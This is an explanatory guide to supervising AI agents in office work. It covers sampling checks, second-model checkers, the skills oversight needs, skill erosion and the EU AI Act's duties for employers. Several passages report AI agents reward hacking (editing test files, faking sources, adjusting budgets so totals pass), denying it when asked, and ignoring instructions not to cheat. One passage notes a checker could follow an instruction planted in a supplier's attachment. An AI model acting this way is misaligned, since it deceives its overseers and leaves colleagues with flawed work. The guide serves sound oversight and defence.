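Even low cheating rates add up. At the rates in the table, a team that delegated 200 tasks a month could expect one or two cases of cheating with GPT-6.2 Astra, eight with Claude Fable 5.2 and about 100 with Grok 4.7. Real tasks may offer more or fewer shortcuts than Gray Swan's scenarios. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also reports a warning that such a model may behave worse when the stakes are higher. That risk is a reason for care, but a cheating rate on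 ordinary tasks doesn't measure it.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

The agent's reasoning can be more revealing. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby data. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for what it did (quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). A reviewer who searches the reasoning for words like "skip", "assume" or "instead" may find some of these cases, but the other 28% of episodes had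 no such rationale.

### What this means for tests the agent can see

The acceptance tests in Hannah's work item are that every date and price has a note with its source and that the channel budgets add up. An agent can pass both tests without doing the work properly. It could attach a plausible source to a price it never looked up, or change the radio budget by €400 to make the total come out right.

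Agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even while mentioning them in their reasoning, according to MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. Hannah should therefore keep the tests visible, so the agent knows what a finished brief should contain, and add checks of her own that she doesn't describe in the work item. She might open three of the sources or compare the radio budget with the media plan. She should vary these checks, particularly if the agent stores memories of earlier reviews.

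She should also keep the test out of the agent's reach. For *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which agents could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. An office agent could do the equivalent by changing a formula in the spreadsheet that checks its totals, so she should keep the master copy in a folder the agent can't edit.

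### Checks for office work

Hannah picks a price in the brief, opens the document named in its note and finds the price there. She checks that the price is for the right product, period and currency, and that the document is current. Then she picks a decision from the kickoff transcript and looks for it in the brief, since checking only what is in the brief can't reveal what the agent left out.

**Opening a random sample** suits a batch of similar items, such as product descriptions or supplier records. A spreadsheet's random number function can choose the rows. Choosing by eye tends to favor items that are near the top or look strange, and an agent's errors may be in other items. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that an agent started doing random things after 30 minutes or an hour, so the first 20 items could be the best of the batch.

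Hannah can test **edge cases**, which are unusual items that a simple rule might get wrong. If the agent updated delivery dates, she can check the supplier with two warehouses, the order that someone canceled and reinstated, and the two companies with nearly the same name. These items are more likely than average to be wrong, so she shouldn't use them to estimate the error rate for the whole batch.

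**A second reviewer**, preferably someone who knows the subject, can catch errors the first one misses. A colleague who is only asked to "take a look" is likely to skim. Hannah will learn more by giving her colleague the original request and the sources, but not the agent's summary, and asking whether the budget section matches the approved plan. If each of them independently catches 70% of errors, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. They will miss more if they overlook the same things or if each relies on the other to read carefully.

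### How many items to check

Suppose an agent has rewritten 2,000 entries in a product catalog. If a share p of them contain an error and Hannah checks n entries at random, the chance that she finds at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term in brackets is the chance that one entry is correct. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n entries she checks are correct, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of finding at least one error. With an error rate of 5% and 20 checks, that chance is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. For a 95% chance, she needs 59 checks.

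| Error rate | Chance of finding an error in 20 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |

Hannah doesn't know the error rate beforehand, so she has to choose the highest rate she would accept. If she chooses 5% and finds no errors in 59 entries, she can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%. But a rate just under 5% would still mean almost 100 errors in the catalog.

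The formula is accurate only if Hannah chooses the entries at random, because the first 59 in the list could differ from the rest. The batch also has to be large compared with the sample. In a small batch, each correct entry she sets aside makes the next one noticeably more likely to be wrong, so the formula understates her chance of finding an error. If exactly two of 40 emails contain an error and she reads 20, the formula gives a 64% chance of finding at least one, but the actual chance is 76%.

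The formula also assumes that she recognizes every error she sees, and this assumption matters more in practice. If she recognizes only 70% of them, a 5% error rate is effectively 3.5%. Her chance of catching at least one error in 20 checks falls to 51%, and she needs 85 checks for a 95% chance. Checking fewer entries carefully can therefore be better than skimming many.

If the catalog has 100 errors, checking 59 entries would find about three on average, and correcting those three would leave 97. Hannah needs to find out what caused them, such as an old currency table, and have every affected entry redone. If a single error would be serious, as with payments or medical instructions, someone has to check every item instead of a sample.

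### When the review falls to colleagues

The rule for deciding whether delegation saves time includes review time. At one minute per entry, 59 checks take about an hour. Hannah can avoid that hour by passing the catalog on unchecked, but then somebody else has to find the errors, probably without knowing what she asked for or which sources the agent used.

Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University use the term "workslop" for AI-made material that people pass on in this state. MacLellan (2025) reports that they define it as content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Gizmodo quotes their complaint that it "shifts the burden of the work downstream" to the recipient, who must interpret, correct or redo it.

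Researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025, according to BetterUp. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that about 40% said they regularly received workslop, and that each case took them nearly two hours. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month per person. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop. Most came from coworkers, though 18% went from staff to their managers, according to The Decoder.

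These figures are rough because respondents had to guess which material came from AI. They may have blamed AI for ordinary bad work or overlooked good AI work. BetterUp also sells services that it presents as a remedy. The survey covered AI-made content in general, not agents' output on task boards, so it can't show whether the burden is larger there. It could be, because an agent can produce more material with less human attention.

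Colleagues often don't know they should check. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% had presented AI-generated material as their own. More than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks, though many also reported gains in efficiency.

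The person who delegated the work should normally review it before anyone else has to use it. If Hannah can't check everything, she can write a short note when she passes it on:

> An agent drafted this. I checked every price and 20 of the 60 dates against their sources. I haven't checked the section on competitors.

With this note, her colleague knows where to look and can reject the work if the competitor section is the part that matters. With only "Done", they would have had to discover this themselves.

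### Using a second model as a checker

A second language model can read all 2,000 entries in the time Hannah takes to read a few, and can work through a long action log that no person would finish. Gabor and colleagues found that a model acting as judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and that adding tests the agent hadn't seen improved detection only slightly. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, a software check did far better than the human testers.

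But a checking model also misses things. The AI Security Institute used one to read each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it against cases people had found by hand. The Institute still treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its tool found, and warns that the tool may have overlooked others. Efroni thinks human inspection and model judges may both be unreliable.

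The clear cases in *EvilGenie*, such as editing a test file, which is plainly cheating, were also easier to judge than many office cases. Two experienced marketers might disagree about whether a brief gives the agency enough information to set a price, and the checker may not know that this agency always asks about image rights. A checker built on the same model as the agent may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. If the agent read a planted instruction in a supplier's attachment, the checker may follow it too.

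Hannah can reduce some of these problems by having a model from another company check the work, giving it the request, the sources and the finished object, but not the agent's summary. She should ask for a list of discrepancies with the exact location of each, because she can look up "row 412 has the 2025 price" in seconds, while a verdict of "pass" gives her nothing to verify. The checker needs only read access, since any corrections it made would be new changes for somebody to review.

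Efroni's benchmark contains known opportunities to cheat so that software can record when an agent takes one. Hannah can use the same idea to measure how much the checker misses. She could put 20 errors of different kinds into a copy of the catalog and count how many the checker finds. If it finds every wrong price but no missing safety warnings, she knows to check for missing warnings herself.

A good checker also makes the supervisor less likely to find an error in her own random sample. Suppose 5% of the entries in a catalog have errors, and the checker catches 80% of them. Once those are corrected, the error rate is 1%, and she needs about 300 random checks, instead of 59, for a 95% chance of finding an error. Her time is then better spent on the entries where a mistake would do the most harm, and on the kinds of error that the checker missed in her test.

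## The skills supervision takes, and how they are gained and lost

Checking a sample of an agent's work protects Hannah only if she can recognize errors. No setting can give her that ability. It depends on what she knows, how much she trusts the agent and how well she is concentrating, and working with agents can change all three.

### Five abilities

Hannah needs to know the work itself, because she can't spot a wrong answer without some idea of the right one. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, expect physicians who know a disease well to be better at noticing when a diagnostic system is wrong. Such knowledge doesn't transfer far, and even an experienced programmer may miss mistakes in an unfamiliar language.

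A supervisor also needs to understand the agent, including what it can access and what it does well. Crane knew his own company's software but didn't know that a token for managing web domains could also delete storage. An agent's strengths are hard to guess because they are uneven. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, 2026) describes this unevenness as a "jagged technology frontier". An agent might summarize 300 customer comments well and then miscount the complaints, so Hannah can infer little about the count from a good summary.

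Giving clear instructions seems to be a skill of its own. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) used data on 667 people to estimate each person's ability to solve problems alone and, separately, with AI. Help from GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and help from a small Llama model by 23. People who were better at working out other people's perspectives got better results with AI, but not when working alone. They may be quicker to notice what information the model lacks and include it in the request. The study doesn't show that teaching people to do this would improve their results.

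Calibrated doubt means doubting an output in proportion to its chance of being wrong. The best-known failure to do this is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. According to Sterz and colleagues, automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational to spend attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can turn into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Hannah might check every price in an agent's first ten briefs, find them all correct and stop checking, then miss an outdated price after the company issues a new price list.

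People can also doubt too much, so measuring calibration requires both the share of errors a person catches and the share of correct entries they wrongly question. Suppose a batch of 50 entries contains ten errors. Hannah questions 12 entries and finds eight of the errors, so she catches 80% of them and wrongly questions 10% of the 40 correct entries. Tom questions 30 entries and finds nine of the errors, so he catches 90% of them, but he also questions 21 correct entries, more than half, which somebody then has to recheck.

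Seeing the agent's answer first can distort a supervisor's judgment. For example, a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant is more likely to judge the risk to be high. Systems that make people think about a case for themselves before deciding seem to reduce this effect, although people like them less. Hannah could write down roughly what she expects the radio budget to be before she opens the agent's version.

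Finally, a supervisor must be able to control their own attention. Even someone who knows both the work and the agent will miss errors when exhausted. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Telling that person to concentrate wouldn't help much, so the employer has to change the job.

### Power and motive

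A supervisor can have all five abilities and still prevent nothing. Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that it is effective only if the person in charge meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what effects it has.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
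- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

Strength in one condition can't make up for the lack of another. An expert with a broken stop button can only watch. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible, which gives them a short formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

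A colleague who sees an agent working on a Jira board but can't interact with it lacks causal power, however much they know. Someone who unknowingly starts six agents by tidying the board lacks epistemic access. On this account, neither is morally responsible for failing to stop a bad run, even if they are listed as the assignee. The conditions come from philosophical argument and earlier research, not from a new experiment, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough.

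*Don't blame me* (2026), which describes an experiment involving a drone crash, bears on causal power. It reports that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, than participants who had one. These results concern participants' perceptions, so they don't show that the first group supervised worse. But they suggest that a supervisor whose employer gives them no way to intervene may not feel responsible.

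A supervisor's fitting intentions depend partly on incentives. If Hannah's bonus rises with the number of briefs she delivers, she has a reason not to look for faults in them. Requiring her to explain her decisions could encourage careful checking. But if she has to file a report only when she overrules the agent, she may let a doubtful brief through to avoid the paperwork.

What a company calls its agents may also affect motive. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers from the United States, Canada and the European Union, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*. The researchers asked the managers to review five documents with built-in errors. They told some that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee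 had.

Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference. But among the 23% whose companies list AI agents on organization or workflow charts, managers who believed they were checking an AI employee's work caught 7 percentage points fewer errors than those who believed they were checking an AI tool's. This was a relative drop of about 16%, which implies that managers in this group caught only about 44% of the errors even with the "tool" label (7 / 0.16). Those given the "employee" label also assigned less of the accountability to themselves and asked for additional review more often.

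The subgroup contains about 290 people across three labels, so somebody should repeat the experiment before companies rely on the result. Wiles and colleagues suggest naming a person who is responsible for each agent's work. That takes little effort and makes sense even if the effect turns out to be smaller.

### Leading agents and leading people

Mollick calls the skills for working with agents "management 101". *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested part of that idea. In the experiment, 249 people each led six teams of three humans and six teams of three AI agents running on GPT-4o. About half led the human teams first.

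The teams solved puzzles, such as finding the fault in a machine. Each member held some clues that nobody else had, and followers could talk only to the leader. The leader had to collect the clues before time ran out and then divide 100 points among five possible answers. The scoring rewarded leaders whose confidence matched the evidence, so if the clues left two answers equally likely, the best response was 50 points for each. Good leaders, one standard deviation above average, solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for leaders one standard deviation below average.

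People who led agents well usually led humans well too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after a correction for measurement error. Six puzzles measure anybody's skill imperfectly, and random error makes two related skills look less related than they are. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

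A perfectly reliable test has a reliability of 1. Here the correction divides the raw correlation, 0.67, by about 0.83. The corrected figure better estimates how closely the skills are related, but a company that tested its own staff would have only the raw scores. At the raw correlation, one score accounts for about 45% of the variation in the other.

Some of the overlap between skill at leading people and skill at leading agents comes from being good at puzzles or typing quickly. After the researchers removed the effects of these "hard skills" and of general problem-solving ability, the raw correlation between the two was 0.52 and the corrected one 0.69. Good leaders of people and good leaders of agents both asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers, but didn't write more words. Five measures of communication together accounted for only 14% of the variation in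 skill at leading people and 8% at leading agents.

The experiment is encouraging for an ordinary supervisor like Hannah, but narrow. It suggests that people who are good at drawing information out of a team can do the same with agents, and that a company shouldn't look for supervisors only among its technical staff. Age, gender, ethnicity and education didn't predict success with either kind of team.

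The correlation doesn't show that a good manager will catch an agent's failures. The agents in the experiment only answered questions. They couldn't email a client or delete a folder, so leaders had no permissions to set and no actions to undo. The correlation also doesn't show that experience of managing people makes someone better with agents, since another trait, such as curiosity, could help with both. Weidmann and colleagues say the next step is to compare the scores with leaders' success in real jobs.

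### The ironies of automation

Supervisors can also lose skills they once had. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how this could happen to operators of automated industrial plants. She argued that engineers automate a plant partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

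Taking over is hard because unused skills fade. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may be a beginner again, yet they usually have to step in when something has gone wrong and the work takes more skill than normal. Their knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators wouldn't have. Hannah, for example, wrote campaign briefs for years before she delegated one, but a colleague who joins this year to supervise the brief-writing agent may never write any.

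Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a screen for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators also need time to understand the current situation. In manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Hannah has the same difficulty when an agent asks a question at four o'clock about a task she assigned at nine. If she answers immediately, she has to rely on whatever she still remembers.

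Hannah has some advantages over a plant operator. The operator may have seconds to react, but Hannah can often stop the agent and spend an hour reading. The agent's log is also more likely to overwhelm than bore her, so the half-hour limit doesn't apply directly. The fading of knowledge is the more worrying parallel, because it doesn't depend on how fast things happen.

Bainbridge's main remedy was practice. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator. Classroom teaching without practical exercises would leave them with knowledge they didn't understand and soon forgot. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training should also teach general problem-solving strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

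### The argument that supervising erodes skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents and summarizes it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors have to pursue their own goals while judging a long series of actions, and the agent produces more than they can read. They cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan, and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Each shortcut leaves them one less occasion to look for evidence or consider another explanation. With less practice, their judgment gets worse and they depend on the agent more.

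Mitchell and colleagues fear that this could also make the agents worse. AI developers commonly train models on people's reactions to their output. Suppose tired reviewers approve 95 of 100 flawed plans that sound confident, but only 80 of 100 good plans that list what is still uncertain. A developer who treated approval as success would be training the model to sound confident. The new model's plans would be easier to skim, so reviewers would scrutinize them even less, and the next round of training would make the model sound more confident still.

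This loop is possible but was not observed in the paper. It can arise only if developers train on approvals without checking them against a better measure of quality. Developers can break it by having careful reviewers recheck a sample of approved work.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, most of them drawn from research on automation, psychology and interface design. These proposals have not been tested as a program for supervising agents.

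**Practice without AI** is the closest to Bainbridge's advice, and it can take little extra time. In the earlier example, Hannah saved an average of 26.5 minutes on each brief she delegated. If she wrote one brief in every ten herself, she would save about 239 minutes over ten briefs instead of 265.

**Planted errors** show whether a supervisor is still catching mistakes, and a supervisor who misses one may need a break or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A team can avoid much of this problem by telling people that it plants errors, revealing them afterward, and planting them only in practice copies, which also keeps false prices out of real brochures. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring supervisors this way is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

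**Breaks and rotation** limit fatigue. Rotation can mean switching people between jobs, or having them do the same job sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The second is usually better for an office team, because moving Hannah to invoices would leave the briefs with somebody who doesn't know the campaigns.

**Separate reviewers** avoid the problem of motive because they gain nothing from approving the work. But they may know less about the request, and delegation also takes up their time.

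Unlike telling people to be careful, breaks, rotation, planted errors and separate reviewers don't depend on tired supervisors noticing that they are tired.

### What the experiments show

The argument is that people who rely on AI while learning a job learn less, and that people who already know a job lose their skill by supervising.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the claim about learning in a randomized trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All knew Python, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and only one group had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

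The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It scored 50% on the quiz, while the group without AI scored 67%. The gap was widest on debugging (finding out what is wrong with code and why), the quiz skill closest to reviewing an agent's work. The engineers without AI ran into more errors during the task, and Anthropic, which published an account of the trial, suspects that they learned by fixing those errors.

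How people used the assistant also mattered. The researchers watched screen recordings and found six patterns:

| How engineers used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix problems for them | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
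| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the ones who asked questions may have been keener to learn. Still, the seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the engineers without AI and took no longer, so using AI doesn't have to prevent learning. The engineers took the quiz right after the task, so it didn't measure what they would remember a year later.

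Larger experiments have had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People got better results while they had AI, but did worse and gave up more often without it. Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers. Persistence matters in supervision too, because finding the source of a wrong figure can take several tries.

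A widely quoted study of brain activity adds less evidence than its publicity suggests. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays over three sessions, each using a language model, a search engine or no tools. They measured the participants' brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG). The language model group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was least closely linked, and had trouble quoting their own essays. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions. Those who stopped using the language model still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands.

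Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study with the original paper's design needed about 159 participants. They also find that the original paper contradicts itself about which group quoted better in the fourth session. Its analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical comparisons, and it is unclear how the researchers corrected for that number. Without a correction, 1,000 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 false positives by chance.

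The critics also question what the measurements mean, since weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thought. People who used a search engine were as good at quoting their essays as people who used no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that relying on any tool does harm. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports scientists' warnings against reading too much into the experiment. Even a flawless version would measure essay writing rather than the ability to catch an agent's mistakes.

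There is therefore reasonably good evidence that relying on AI can hold back learning. It is plausible that months of supervising agents also erode an expert's existing skill, but none of these experiments tests this. The rise in code reviewers' approvals over time doesn't settle the question either.

### Three objections

Some people think supervisors will adapt, as they did to search engines. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) offers some support from a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft. In the survey, 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills with AI. But people can overestimate what they have learned, especially when the AI's help makes the work look good.

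Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent needs authority to act and takes much more effort to supervise. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. These arguments are better than their appeal to the EEG study.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) suggests that both sides may be partly right. The study followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with programmers qualifying for these contests when they use AI alongside practice, but not when they use it instead of practice. Two programmers can produce equally good work with AI while only one of them is still learning, so a manager has to see some of what they do without AI to tell them apart.

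Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem by giving clearer explanations and fuller logs. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say that a person needs judgment to use an explanation and that a wrong one can mislead. Better explanations and logs also won't help a supervisor who has no time to read them.

The hardest objection to answer is that better-aligned models, which do what people want more reliably, will need less watching. Mitchell and colleagues reply that current models haven't reached that point, and that no agent can satisfy users who want conflicting things. But the objection has force even if models aren't perfect. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of 1,000 tasks and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures, so 20 get through. If a better agent fails on only 1% and the supervisor, now out of practice, catches just 40%, six get through, so colleagues and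 customers still see fewer errors.

If the company responds to the better agent by letting it make payments, those six failures may still cost more than the earlier 20. The supervisor will also get little practice, because someone who reviews 20 tasks a week would meet a failure only about once every five weeks. This is an example of Bainbridge's last irony, that the automated systems that least often need human intervention may require the most operator training.

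### What training changes

The best-supported advice is to let people practice on real mistakes and tell them how they did. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors during training could become better at spotting such errors later, but they note that the benefits of such measures have been inconsistent. The survey by Mittal and colleagues fits this advice, since people who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, but it recorded only their impressions and didn't test their ability to notice failures.

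*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed experiments in which AI systems advised people. It looked for synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Synergy was somewhat higher in studies where people were told whether their decisions had turned out right, though this finding is tentative. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not fully explain these results.

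Feedback is often missing from office work. If a designer quietly corrects a wrong date in Hannah's brief, she never learns that she missed it. A team can fix this by recording errors that people find after approval and showing them to whoever approved the work.

Vendors also offer courses and advice on managing agents. Aquino's article for IBM, which sells AI products, promises readers "new critical thinking skills" for this work and cites an IBM survey in which 51% of executives expected generative AI to weaken critical thinking. That forecast doesn't show that the article's advice helps anyone catch more errors. Evidence for leadership training in general has the same weakness, because studies seldom isolate the training's effect, according to Weidmann and colleagues.

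A buyer should ask whether a course's graduates catch more errors than similar people who haven't taken it, in work they haven't seen before and some weeks after the course ends. A certificate may help an employer meet a legal duty to train staff, but it doesn't show whether the training helps people catch more errors.

A team that runs its own test needs to plant enough errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate with useful precision. If Hannah catches eight out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If she catches 32 out of 40, the range narrows to about 64% to 91%. Planting ten errors a month for four months would reach 40 without taking up a whole day of her time. The exercises and tests below use ordinary work items and need no special software.

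| Skill | How to practice it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the work | Do one task in ten without AI, and have new staff do several before they supervise any | Have the supervisor complete a task unaided, and ask a colleague who knows the work to judge it |
| Knowing the agent | Try it on harmless tasks of different kinds, and repeat them after major updates | Ask the supervisor to predict which files it can open and which of ten tasks it will get right, then compare |
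| Giving clear instructions | Rewrite vague work items, and have a colleague from another team point out what is missing | Give the description to someone who missed the kickoff meeting and count the questions they have to ask |
| Doubting the right things | Review practice copies with planted errors, and see the answers afterward | Measure both the share of errors caught and the share of correct items wrongly questioned |
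| Controlling attention | Review in short sessions with breaks, and note an expected answer before reading the agent's | Compare the share of planted errors caught at the start and end of a session |
| Intervening | Rehearse stopping a run, revoking access and restoring a file | Time a surprise drill on dummy items, and count the changes the agent makes before it stops |

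## What law and official guidance ask of employers

Hannah can practice spotting errors, but only her employer can give her more time for review or the authority to switch off an agent. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, makes some of this a legal duty. How much depends on what the employer uses the agent for.

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, as Asana and Atlassian do. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a deployer as a person or organization that uses a system "under its authority" for professional purposes. When Hannah assigns a brief at work, her company is the deployer. A freelance consultant who uses an agent is also a deployer. The Act also covers companies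 outside the EU if people use the agent's output inside it.

In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the Act's transparency rules that explain who counts as a deployer. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control. Hannah's company isn't the deployer of a design agency's AI if it only commissions a brochure, but it probably is if Hannah chooses the agency's AI tools or directs their use.

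The agent has no duties under the Act, so an employer can't answer a regulator by blaming the agent. Contract and liability law, rather than the Act, govern who compensates a customer if an agent emails the wrong price, and these laws differ between countries. Employment law governs whether the company may discipline Hannah for the mistake.

### What applies in December 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They softened the duty to train staff and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include some software for managing workers.

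| Provision | Who has the duty | Wording changed in 2026 | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Yes | 2 February 2025, with the new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | No | 2 December 2027 for worker management |
| Article 26, deployers' duties | Deployers of high-risk systems | No | 2 December 2027 for worker management |

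Only Article 4 of the AI Act already binds an employer who uses an agent for campaign briefs. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), employers used to have to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they must "take measures to support the development" of it. These measures must take account of what staff already know, how they will use the AI and whom it will affect. Under the new text, employers don't have to guarantee any individual's level of literacy.

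The Commission had wanted to move the main responsibility to itself and the member states. Aholainen's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the European data protection authorities objected, arguing that organizations should keep a direct duty. The final wording is a compromise. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which contains the amendments, explains that the duty was softened because a strict one didn't suit every kind of organization and burdened smaller companies in particular.

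A company that gives Hannah relevant training has probably met this duty even if she still misses errors, while a company that does nothing has not. It is less clear whether a ten-minute video would be enough, though the practical examples the Commission has to publish should help. Employers should check the date and wording of any advice, because Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), published in November, still describes a duty to "ensure adequate AI literacy".

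The Act already bans most emotion recognition at work, so an employer generally can't have an agent judge people's moods from their voices in a kickoff recording. Since August 2026 it has also required that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, which matters if an agent corresponds with customers. Data protection law applies whenever an agent handles personal data.

### When a task system counts as high-risk

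Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including several in employment. *Recital 57*, part of the Act's introductory text, classifies these employment systems as high-risk because they can appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights as workers. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the entry on worker management covers AI intended to make decisions about terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on individual behavior or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance.

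An agent that drafts a brief does none of these things. It may give Tom a follow-up task because he is responsible for pricing, but that depends on his role, not his behavior. The case would be less clear if the agent stored a memory that Tom replies faster than his colleagues and began sending him more of the questions. One such memory might not make the agent high-risk, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, but Hannah would still have good reason to correct the memory.

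**An agent that assigns tasks according to past performance** is very likely high-risk. For example, a support team might have an agent compare people's closing times, reopened tickets and customer ratings, then give the best performers the most important new tickets. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, describes a similar system in a law firm that scores junior lawyers on billing hours, past turnaround times, responsiveness to email and participation in firm activities, then uses the scores to decide which client matters they get. The Commission counts this system as high-risk because it affects the lawyers' present work and long-term careers. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives a simpler example from the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that assigns shifts to the people with the best punctuality records.

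Having the team leader approve each assignment wouldn't take the support agent out of the category, because human involvement doesn't by itself change the classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Act exempts some listed systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. But Faegre Drinker notes that this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which includes automatically evaluating their work performance or reliability.

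The team could have the agent assign tickets by product area and working hours instead. That would probably keep the agent out of the category, because it would be matching tickets to roles and availability. Assigning them by how many open tickets each person has is a little riskier, since that number partly reflects how fast the person works.

Status reports can also bring a system under Annex III. The Commission exempts a system that only compiles attendance records entered by employees themselves, without scoring or flagging anyone. It also excludes a courier company's system that tracks parcels and alerts the employee in charge when a parcel goes off route. By analogy, a report that eleven tasks are late should be exempt, but one that ranks colleagues by how often their tasks are late could count as evaluating them. A résumé screener like monday.com's would fall under Annex III's separate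 entry on recruitment.

### General-purpose agents

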